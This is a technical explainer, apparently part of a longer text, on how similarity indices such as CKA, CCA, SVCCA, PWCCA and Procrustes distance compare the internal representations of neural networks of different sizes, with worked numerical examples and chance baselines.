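# Comparing the internal representations of neural networks of different sizes: similarity measures and their failures

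## What does it mean to compare the insides of two networks of different sizes?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. A layer's activations make up its internal representation. To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs, record the activations, and apply a similarity index, a formula that reduces the two sets of numbers to one score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) describes more than thirty such indices, most of which accept layers of different sizes.

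A cross-scale comparison compares networks that differ in size, which can mean width (the number of neurons in a layer), depth (the number of layers) or the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Researchers usually make these comparisons because a small network is cheaper to train and analyze, and they would like what they learn from it to hold in a large one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, citing studies from 2024 in which the algorithm that a model follows stayed fairly constant across model scale, although the components that carried it out changed. In safety work, developers also assume that findings carry over when they rely, in a large model, on a warning sign that researchers found in the activations of a small one.

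### Why neurons have no partners

Every comparison starts with activation matrices. An activation matrix is a table of a layer's outputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The two invented matrices below show how two networks respond to the same four photographs. The small network's layer has two neurons (S1 and S2), and the larger network's layer has three (L1 to L3).

| Input | S1 | S2 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
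|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 13 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| dog | 13 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| car | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The rows of the two tables correspond because both networks were given the same inputs, but the columns do not. S1 gives 13 for both animals and 1 for both vehicles. No neuron in the larger layer follows that pattern, and the contrast between animals and vehicles is spread over L1, L2 and L3. We also can't subtract one table from the other, because one has two columns and the other has three.

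Comparing the tables entry by entry would be a problem even if the layers had equal widths. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two copies of the same network would show a large entry-by-entry difference if the columns of one were shuffled. When widths differ, they suggest padding the narrower table with columns of zeros or compressing both tables to a common number of columns. Both methods give the tables the same shape but don't determine which columns correspond.

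A wider network may also have several neurons where the narrow one has a single neuron. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) copy a neuron, then halve the outgoing weights of the original and the copy. The layer is now one neuron wider, but the next layer receives exactly the same input as before. Because the two neurons are identical, neither is a better match for the single neuron in the narrow network.

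### Comparing inputs with inputs

Comparing inputs within each network first avoids this problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two patterns of similarity. Its basic measure is the inner product, which multiplies the activations of two inputs neuron by neuron and adds up the results. The Gram matrix contains the inner products between all pairs of inputs. If X is the activation matrix, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ, and with four inputs it has four rows and four columns however many neurons the layer has.

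One preparation comes first. In the raw table the inner product of cat and truck is 13×1 + 7×1 = 20 in the small layer and 11×1 + 9×5 + 9×1 = 65 in the large one. Both are positive merely because every activation is positive. Centring removes this effect by subtracting from each column its own mean (7 and 4 in the small layer; 6, 7 and 5 in the large). The cat then becomes (6, 3) in the small layer and (5, 2, 4) in the large, the truck becomes (−6, −3) and (−5, −2, −4), and their inner product is −45 in both. The remaining entries agree as well, so that one Gram matrix serves for both layers:

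| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 45 | 27 | −27 | −45 |
| dog | 27 | 45 | −45 | −27 |
| car | −27 | −45 | 45 | 27 |
| truck | −45 | −27 | 27 | 45 |

The two tables have no columns in common, but by design they arrange the four photographs identically. Between real networks the agreement is partial, and an index such as CKA measures how strong it is. A Gram matrix contains no information about which neuron did what, so a comparison based on it cannot support a claim about individual neurons.

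### How many directions a layer uses

We can picture each input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Centring moves the mean of these points to the origin. The points usually spread further in some directions than in others. The variance along a direction is the points' average squared distance from the origin, measured along that direction. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

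In the small layer, the principal components happen to be the individual neurons. S1 takes the values 6 and −6, a variance of 36, and S2 takes the values 3 and −3, a variance of 9. In the large layer, the first component combines L1, L2 and L3 in the proportions 2, 2 and 1, and the second combines them in the proportions 1, −2 and 2. Their variances are again 36 and 9. The third component has zero variance, so the extra neuron adds no dimension to the representation of these inputs.

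All of this can be had from the Gram matrix alone. Its nonzero eigenvalues (the numbers that give the strength of each independent pattern in a matrix) are the variances multiplied by the number of inputs, here 144 and 36. Effective dimension condenses them into one figure, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

(144 + 36)² / (144² + 36²) = 32,400 / 22,032 ≈ 1.47

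The value is 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and 2 when it is split equally between two. In general, it lies between 1 and the number of directions with any variance, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) note in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Physicists and neuroscientists call this quantity the participation ratio. It is useful because an extra direction with very little variance barely changes it, whereas a count of directions with nonzero variance would rise by one.

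*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual estimate of dimensionality is too low when there are few inputs or neurons. Under simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the estimate is roughly 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of neurons and γ the true dimensionality. If the true dimensionality is 100 and there are 1,000 inputs, a layer of 256 neurons would give an estimate of about 67 and a layer of 4,096 neurons about 89. A researcher might then report that the larger network uses more directions, even though only the width had changed.

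Whether that is an error depends on how one regards the narrow layer. The formula treats the observed neurons as a random sample from a larger population, which suits a brain recording. In an artificial network every neuron can be recorded, and Chun and colleagues expected the correction for neurons to matter little. They tested this on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using a layer width of 4,096 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The number of sentences was what mattered. With only a tenth of them, the usual estimate was much too low, and an estimator that averages only over products of distinct inputs corrected this. When a 256-neuron layer is compared with a 4,096-neuron one, it remains open whether the narrow layer is complete in itself or a small sample of what a wider one would contain.

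### What counts as the same

A similarity index is invariant to a change in the activations if that change does not affect its score. Three classes of change matter most, and each contains the one before it.

The mildest transformation reorders the neurons. The next class rotates the whole cloud of points and scales it uniformly, which mixes the neurons together but keeps all angles and multiplies every distance by the same factor. In the example, the large layer is the small one rotated into a space with one more axis. The widest class is all invertible linear maps, meaning those that can be undone. They can also stretch some directions more than others.

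Multiplying S2 by 4 and leaving S1 alone changes the cat's nearest neighbour from the dog to the car. The dog's distance from the cat rises from 6 to 24, while the car's stays at 12, and the Gram entry for cat and dog falls from 27 to −108. The effective dimension is still 1.47 because the eigenvalues, now 144 and 576, keep their four-to-one ratio, although the larger one now belongs to S2. Two layers can therefore have the same effective dimension and group their inputs in opposite ways.

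Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity index should treat a layer and a stretched copy of it as the same, because the next layer can adjust its weights to undo the stretch and the network will behave as before. Kornblith and colleagues disagree because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, learns first along the directions of largest variance, so the scale of a direction affects what a network goes on to learn. They also found that the largest principal components were alike in two networks trained on small images from different random starting weights, which suggests that scale carries information worth keeping. Their practical objection is perhaps stronger. An index that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation gives the same score to every layer that has as many independent neurons as there are inputs. These objections don't apply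 to rotation, since with the usual random starting weights, a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change the typical course of training.

This is a good argument about networks in training, but it has less force for someone who wants to know what could be computed from a finished one. Sometimes even rotated representations shouldn't be treated as the same. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright, which a rotation would scramble. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation in philosophy and the sciences, raises a similar doubt about brains. Their connections are sparse, so a rotated pattern may not be equivalent for the cells that read it. The activations don't determine which class of transformations is right, so the similarity score depends on what the researcher decides to count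 as the same.

### Three things "similar" can mean

Behind the choice of invariance lie different claims that the word "similar" can make, and they come apart.

Two layers can have the same geometry of inputs. Their Gram matrices then agree up to scale, so inputs that are close in one layer are close in the other. The two layers in the table are similar in this sense.

Two layers may instead hold the same information in a form that a linear map can read. Any quantity that can be computed as a weighted sum of neurons in one layer can then also be computed as a weighted sum of neurons in the other. The small layer and its stretched version meet this standard but fail the geometric one, a gap that *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes in general terms. Linear maps are used here because a weighted sum is roughly what a neuron in the next layer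 can compute in one step. Harvey and colleagues connect the two standards by proving that CKA equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, over many uncorrelated targets, when large readout weights are penalized. Reading out the S2 contrast takes a weight of 1/3 from the original layer and 1/12 from the stretched one, so the two layers are equivalent only if weights carry no penalty.

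The strongest claim is that two layers play the same role in producing the output. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that an observer can decode from a layer and information that the rest of the network uses. They cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. A variable may therefore be decodable from both a small and a large model even though only one of them uses it.

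Braun and colleagues show how much a layer's geometry can change while its role stays the same. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. Widening a layer by duplicating neurons can also change its geometry. If we replace S2 in the small layer with sixteen copies, each with a sixteenth of the outgoing weight, the layer has 17 neurons and the same output. But the Gram entry for cat and dog becomes 36 − 16×9 = −108, and the cat's nearest neighbour becomes the car.

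Conversely, two networks with identical hidden activations will give different outputs if their final weights differ. Nor does a good linear fit between two networks' activations show that they compute the same function. When Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one linear network's activations from another's, the quality of the fit depended mainly on the type of solution each network had reached, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

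These examples are constructed, and trained networks may seldom look like them. One reason, given by Braun and colleagues, is that in two-layer linear networks, the solutions that best withstand random noise in their weights all share a single Gram matrix, which the training data completely determine, regardless of the number of hidden neurons. So a narrow and a wide network that reached such solutions on the same data would arrange their inputs identically, and a difference in geometry would be informative. Their experiments on nonlinear digit-recognition networks partly support this, since most of the altered versions lost accuracy faster than the originals under weight noise. No such theorem exists for deep networks, so whether the training data determine their geometry in the same way has to be measured.

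## How do CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes turn two sets of activations into one score?

Common similarity indices can disagree about the same pair of layers, and a small example shows why. Suppose eight photographs cover every combination of three binary properties: animal or vehicle, day or night, and facing left or right. Each property gives a column of eight numbers, with 1/√8 for one value and −1/√8 for the other. These columns, u1, u2 and u3, are centred. They are also orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the inner product of any two is zero.

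Network A has two neurons, whose activations on the eight photographs are u1 and u2. Network B has three neurons, with activations 3u1, u2 and u3. So B encodes everything that A does, but its response to animals versus vehicles is three times as strong, and its third neuron encodes which way the subject faces, which A does not encode.

Let X be the activation matrix of A and Y that of B. Most of the indices start from XᵀY, the table of inner products between A's neurons and B's:

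| | 3u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table has a row for each neuron in A and a column for each neuron in B, so it does not have to be square. The indices differ in how they reduce the table to one number, what they divide that number by, and how they process the activations beforehand.

### CKA

Kornblith and colleagues derived CKA from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues had proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. HSIC starts from the two Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The calculation centres both by subtracting row and column means (multiplication by the matrix H does this), multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by (n − 1)², where n is the number of inputs:

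HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The result is large when pairs of photographs that are alike in A are also alike in B. When the Gram matrices are made of inner products, the sum equals the total of the squared entries of XᵀY, here 3² + 1² = 10, so HSIC is 10/49. Comparing inputs with inputs therefore gives the same number as comparing every neuron in A with every neuron in B, and neither calculation needs A and B to have equal widths.

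HSIC depends on the scale of the activations: doubling everything in B would quadruple it. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by what each network scores against itself. With ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries (the Frobenius norm), the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) = 10 / (√2 × √83) ≈ 0.78

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if those matrices are proportional. Rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly doesn't change it, but stretching one direction more than another does. Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each network, weighting each pair's squared overlap by the product of the two variances. In the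 example, the animal–vehicle direction supplies 9 of the 10 units in the numerator, because B responds to it three times as strongly, which makes its variance nine times as large.

CKA can also compare inputs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel instead of the inner product. The kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. It equals 1 when the activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, so a small σ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that uniform scaling still has no effect. For A and B, RBF CKA is 0.77, 0.75 and 0.76 when the fraction is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. These scores are close to the linear one, and Kornblith and colleagues also found that the two kernels gave similar results in most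 of their experiments.

CKA's numerator is a sum of squares, so chance correlations between unrelated neurons add to it instead of cancelling out. Debiased CKA replaces each HSIC term with an unbiased estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2007, so that unrelated activations score zero on average.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA finds each later pair in the same way, but the new sums must be uncorrelated with those in all earlier pairs. This continues until the narrower network has no directions left, so the number of canonical correlations is the smaller of the two widths.

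In practice a program computes them all at once. It replaces the columns of each activation matrix with an orthonormal basis, Q_X or Q_Y, which amounts to rescaling every direction to the same variance, an operation known as whitening. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y (singular values play the part of eigenvalues for tables that need not be square). Whitening turns B's 3u1 into u1, and the table of inner products becomes

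| | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both singular values are 1. Klabunde and colleagues list two standard ways to condense the correlations into one score, their mean and the mean of their squares. Both equal 1 here. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change it.

The score of 1 also depends on both averages dividing by the smaller width. This leaves u3 out, and the score would stay at 1 however many more neurons B had. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation equals the linear CKA of the whitened layers multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the larger width to the smaller. The whitened A and B have a CKA of 2/√6 ≈ 0.82, and multiplying by √(3/2) gives 1.

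Linear regression predicts each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of the other's neurons and reports R², the share of variance it predicts. Predicting A from B gives 1, but predicting B from A gives 10/11 ≈ 0.91, because A's activations don't vary with the direction the subject faces.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as a dominant one. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by trimming each layer first. Their method has three steps:

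1. Find the principal components of each layer with a singular value decomposition, and keep just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on what remains.
3. Add up the canonical correlations and divide by the size of the smaller layer.

They justified the trimming partly with an experiment. In a network trained to classify small images, they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and accuracy barely changed.

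Raghu and colleagues also gave a thought experiment. Layer P has 50 directions. Layers Q and R each have 200, of which 50 match P's. The other 150 are noise in Q and useful in R. Plain CCA returns fifty correlations of 1 whether P is compared with Q or with R. They argue that trimming distinguishes the two cases, because it reduces Q to 50 directions and leaves R with 200. The number of directions kept does differ, but the final score is 1 for both pairs because the sum of the correlations is divided by 50 each time. Someone comparing a small network with a large one should therefore report how many directions each layer kept, along with the score.

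In the example, B's directions explain 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11 of its variance. A 99% cut keeps all three, so SVCCA gives 1, as CCA does. A 90% cut keeps only two. If B's response to the way the subject faces were slightly stronger than its response to daylight, this cut would keep u1 and u3 and drop u2, and the score would fall to 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same. Stretching a layer can push a direction above or below the cut.

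Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced SVCCA's cutoff with a weighted average of the canonical correlations. They compared a layer throughout training with the same layer at the end, and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The hundred directions that stabilized earliest stayed stable, while the hundred least stable soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, and that a plain average of all the correlations underestimates similarity.

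Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore weights each canonical correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, hᵢ the matching direction in the first network, and xⱼ the activations of that network's j-th neuron. In an artificial test with a known mixture of shared and unshared directions, the plain mean fell steeply as the number of unshared directions increased. SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA hardly changed.

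PWCCA takes its weights from only one network, so the score can change when the networks swap places. For A and B the score is 1 either way, because all their canonical correlations are 1. But suppose that A's second neuron were u4, a new vector orthogonal to the others, and that B had only the neurons 3u1 and u2. The canonical correlations would then be 1 and 0. PWCCA would be 0.5 with weights from A and 0.75 with weights from B, because B's shared direction is three times as strong as its unshared one.

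### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, with reflections allowed. Schönemann published an exact solution for this rotation. After the rotation, the inner product between the two activation matrices equals the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, known as the nuclear norm. In the example, that sum is 3 + 1 = 4.

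Rotating one cloud onto the other requires both to have the same number of axes, so Williams and colleagues suggest zero-padding or compression. Padding with zeros places A's flat cloud of points in B's three-dimensional space without changing any inner product. The squared distance remaining after rotation is 2 + 11 − 2×4 = 5, where 2 and 11 are the sums of squared activations in A and B. The stretched direction contributes (3 − 1)² = 4 and the extra direction contributes 1² = 1.

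This version of the distance grows with the overall size of the activations. Dividing by that size gives the Procrustes cosine:

4 / (√2 × √11) ≈ 0.85

The corresponding angle, about 31 degrees, is one of Williams and colleagues' shape metrics. It ranges from 0 degrees, for clouds of the same shape, to at most 90. Like CKA, it is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling but not by uneven stretching. Some papers, including *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, instead report the fit as an R² between 0 and 1. Readers therefore have to check whether a high number means the representations are similar or different.

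Compression can change the score considerably. Reducing B to two principal components keeps 3u1 and either u2 or u3, which have equal variance. The Procrustes cosine rises to 0.89 if u2 is kept and drops to 0.67 if u3 is kept. Padding avoids this ambiguity, but it counts every direction that the narrower network lacks as a mismatch.

Williams and colleagues show that CCA is the Procrustes problem solved on whitened activations, and they define a parameter α that moves between the two methods. At α = 1 the method is ordinary Procrustes, and at α = 0 it whitens the activations fully, so the choice of α determines how much stretching the activations affects the distance. Williams and colleagues used α = 1 for some of their own calculations, but *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) used α = 0 because the additional invariances make distances easier to interpret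 across layers of different shapes and types.

Williams and colleagues also required their distances to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that two networks close to a third must be reasonably close to each other. Anyone who clusters many networks by similarity relies on this. Mean canonical correlation can violate it when widths differ. Suppose network A has activations u1 and u2, B has u1, u2 and u3, and C has u1, u2 and u4, where the four activations are uncorrelated. If distance is one minus the mean canonical correlation, A is at distance 0 from both B and C, yet B and C are 1/3 apart. A small network could therefore appear identical to two large ones that differ from each other.

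Williams and colleagues also found violations of the triangle inequality in real data. Using one minus the Procrustes cosine as the distance, they found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image networks at an early layer. Taking the arccosine, which turns the cosine into an angle, removes these violations. Taking the arccosine of CKA also gives a proper distance.

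### Where the scores part

For the same two networks, the mean canonical correlation is 1, the Procrustes cosine is 0.85 and linear CKA is 0.78. Removing the differences between A and B one at a time shows which ones affect each index.

| Index | B = 3u1, u2, u3 | Stretch only: 3u1, u2 | Extra direction only: u1, u2, u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine after whitening | 0.816 | 1 | 0.816 |
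| Procrustes cosine | 0.853 | 0.894 | 0.816 |
| Linear CKA | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.816 |

The stretch has no effect in the first two rows because both measures are invariant to invertible linear maps. The extra direction has no effect on mean canonical correlation because that measure divides by the smaller width, but it does affect the score in the second row, where the formula divides by the size of both layers.

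CKA and the Procrustes cosine have the same invariances but still differ by almost 0.08. Williams and colleagues trace the difference to two details of the formulas. CKA sums the squared singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. CKA also normalizes by the sizes of the covariance matrices, while Procrustes normalizes by the sizes of the activation matrices. Squaring gives the strongest direction more weight. The stretch lowers CKA by 0.22 and the Procrustes cosine by only 0.11. After the stretch, adding u3 lowers the Procrustes cosine by 0.04 and CKA by only 0.005. So a capacity that only the larger network has can leave CKA almost unchanged if it accounts for little of the variance.

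### Distances and neighbours

Two further indices use only how the inputs are arranged relative to one another, so they can compare layers of any two widths. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each network, then compares the two lists. The comparison traditionally uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The RSA score can in principle range from −1 to 1. For A and B, it is 0.80, using Euclidean distances between the 28 pairs of photographs.

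Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap needs still less. For each input, it takes the k nearest inputs in each network and counts how many are in both sets, then averages over inputs and divides by k. In the notation of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), with m inputs and Nₖ(i) for the neighbours of input i, the score is

(1/mk) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)|

The nearest-neighbour score is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both networks and 0 if no input has any neighbours in common. It depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on their distances, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses. The score is therefore unchanged by any transformation, even a nonlinear one, that preserves each input's neighbours. Stretching can change the neighbours and so the score.

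With k = 3, B's neighbours for each photograph are the three others with the same kind of subject. In A, the nearest photograph is the one that differs only in which way the subject faces, because the two have the same activations in A, and four more are tied for the remaining two places. The overlap ranges from 1/3 to 1 depending on how the program breaks the ties, and averages 2/3 if it breaks them at random. The exact ties come from the simplified example, but near-ties are common enough in real activations that small disturbances can reorder neighbours.

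The overlap also depends on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it must approach 1 as k approaches the number of inputs, n. Two unrelated networks share a fraction k/(n − 1) of neighbours on average. This chance level is 3/7 for the eight photographs but only about 0.01 for the setting Huh and colleagues used in 2024, with k = 10 and 1,024 pairs of images and captions. An overlap of 0.1 would be ten times chance in their setting but far below chance for the photographs.

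### Matching layers of networks trained from different starts

Because many formulas are defensible, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test with a known answer. They train two networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in the other should be the one in the same position. An index passes if it usually gives that layer the highest score.

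They trained ten convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Each network had ten layers, and the test left out the last, which produces the class scores, so guessing among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten encoders that they had trained to translate English into German. The encoders came from Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each encoder has twelve sublayers, and the researchers recorded activations at four points in each, so the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across those points.

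| Index | Convolutional networks (%) | Transformer encoders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
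| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 of the median | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA found the right layer almost every time, while most of the CCA variants did no better than guessing. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the layer structure. HSIC and CKA differ only in normalization, so the gap between their results shows how much normalization contributes.

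CCA's 1.4% accuracy is well below chance, which suggests that it systematically prefers wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues don't explain this, but a plausible cause is that the layers of these networks differ greatly in size. A wider layer gives CCA more directions to match, so CCA may score a larger layer above the correct one. In the Transformer, where all sublayers have the same width, every index passes the test, and linear CKA does worse than mean squared CCA at three of the four recording points. The test therefore supports CKA strongly for layers of unequal size and only weakly otherwise.

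The Transformers also contain a pattern that CCA cannot detect. One operation inside each sublayer rescales every neuron separately. Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations before and after this operation, and CCA gave identical results because it is invariant to such rescaling. After the rescaling, CKA showed this pattern, a checkerboard, consistently across the networks. Attention sublayers (which move information between words) resembled other attention sublayers, and feed-forward sublayers (which process each word separately) resembled one another.

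The test is a limited guide to comparing networks of different sizes. It checks only whether an index ranks the correct layer first. An index can do that even if all its scores are too high or too low, so passing the test doesn't make a CKA of 0.8 easier to interpret. The networks in the test also had identical architectures, so each layer had a counterpart at the same position, which isn't true of a 12-layer network and a 48-layer one. Kornblith and colleagues describe Procrustes distance in an appendix but did not include it in the test.

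### The indices as comparisons of linear readouts

The formulas have so far come from geometry and statistics. The link that Harvey and colleagues draw between CKA and linear readouts extends to several of the other indices. Let z be a target, with one desired value for each of M inputs, and let Xw be a linear readout. The best weights w maximize

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

This objective rewards agreement with the target and subtracts a penalty determined by the matrix G(X) = aC + bI, where C is the covariance matrix of the neurons and I is the identity matrix. The coefficient a sets the penalty on large readout values, and b sets the penalty on large weights.

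Harvey and colleagues take the inner product of the two networks' best readouts and average it over uncorrelated targets of equal variance. Normalizing this average gives linear CKA when a = 0 and, for networks of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation when b = 0. When a = 1 and b is positive, the average squared distance between the readouts gives GULP, which lies between these two measures.

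Suppose the target in the example is u1 + u2 + u3, which combines the three properties equally. With a penalty only on the weights, the best readout from A is proportional to u1 + u2, and the best readout from B is proportional to 9u1 + u2 + u3. The 9 appears because B's first neuron is three times as active and gets three times the weight, since weight on a more active neuron adds more to the readout for the same penalty. The cosine between the two readouts is 10/(√2 × √83) ≈ 0.78, which is the CKA of the two networks. With a penalty only on the size of the readout, B's readout becomes u1 + u2 + u3 and the cosine becomes 0.82, the value for whitened layers of unequal width.

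Harvey and colleagues prove that when the Procrustes distance between two layers is small, their best readouts are close on average. The reverse holds only for layers of low effective dimension, so two high-dimensional layers can have similar best readouts on average and still be far apart in Procrustes distance.

These results give a CKA score a concrete meaning, but only as an average over targets that may interest no one. Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement for the most and least favourable targets. The lowest agreement in the example is 0, which occurs when the target is u3, because B's readout reproduces u3 exactly while A's best readout is zero for every photograph. To find out whether a particular quantity is available in both a small and a large network, a researcher can compare the readouts of that quantity alone, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons that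 start from a definite hypothesis.

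## Why can two unrelated networks score as highly similar?

Two unrelated networks often have a CKA well above zero, so a score of 0.78 means little without that baseline for the same inputs. When there are too few inputs for the width of the layers, chance correlations between unrelated neurons add up to a large score. Scores also rise because both networks receive the same inputs. If two photographs look nearly identical, almost any network, even an untrained one, will respond to both in nearly the same way. Statistical corrections remove the chance correlations but not the agreement that comes from the inputs.

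### Layers as wide as the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved the extreme case. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers of width p on the same n inputs. Suppose that both have rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, which requires p to be at least n. Let s be any index whose score stays the same when an invertible linear map acts on its first layer. Then, for every third layer Z,

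s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

We prove this by finding an invertible map A that turns X into Y. If p = n, both tables are square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y works because XA = XX⁻¹Y = Y. If p is larger than n, we add p − n linearly independent rows to each table, at right angles to the existing rows, to get square, invertible tables X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and turns X′ into Y′, so it also turns the first n rows, X, into Y. An invertible map doesn't change the score, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

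When Z = Y, X gets the same score against Y as Y gets against itself, even if X is a table of random numbers.

CCA doesn't require the two layers to have equal widths, because its score depends only on which patterns weighted sums of each layer's neurons can produce. Once a layer has n − 1 linearly independent neurons, its weighted sums can produce every centred pattern over n inputs, so all its canonical correlations with any other layer are 1.

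Kornblith and colleagues note that some networks, especially convolutional ones, have more neurons in a layer than there are examples in the training set. One of their networks has 96 channels in its early layers, each applied at 32 × 32 positions of a CIFAR-10 image, which makes 98,304 activations per image. The training set has 50,000 images, so CCA on such a layer would need more images than the network was trained on.

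### The chance baseline of CCA

Below that width, the score of unrelated layers rises gradually. Suppose a small layer has p₁ neurons, a large one has p₂, and all activations are independent Gaussian noise over n inputs. Each neuron's vector of centred activations sums to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The large layer's neurons span a random p₂-dimensional subspace of that space.

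Now take a column of length 1 that has nothing to do with the large layer. Its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over the n − 1 dimensions, so a share p₂/(n − 1) of it falls inside the span of the large layer. CCA represents the small layer by p₁ such columns, and the sum of the squared canonical correlations is the total squared length that falls inside. That sum is p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. Dividing by the number of correlations, p₁, gives the chance baseline for the mean squared correlation:

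p₂ / (n − 1)

With widths of 768 and 4,096 and 10,000 inputs, the baseline is 4,096/9,999 ≈ 0.41, because the width of the small layer cancels out. If the same small layer is compared with an unrelated layer of its own width, the baseline is only 768/9,999 ≈ 0.08. Comparing one small network with progressively larger ones would therefore show similarity growing with size, even if all of them were noise. Reducing the baseline for the 4,096-neuron layer to 0.05 requires about 82,000 inputs. At 4,097 inputs the baseline is exactly 1, and the theorem applies.

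The mean of the unsquared correlations has a higher baseline, between 0.41 and 0.64 in this example, because squaring shrinks numbers between 0 and 1. SVCCA has a lower baseline because it first removes some of each layer's directions. If 1,500 of the 4,096 directions remained, the mean squared correlation would average about 0.15 by chance.

### The chance baseline of CKA

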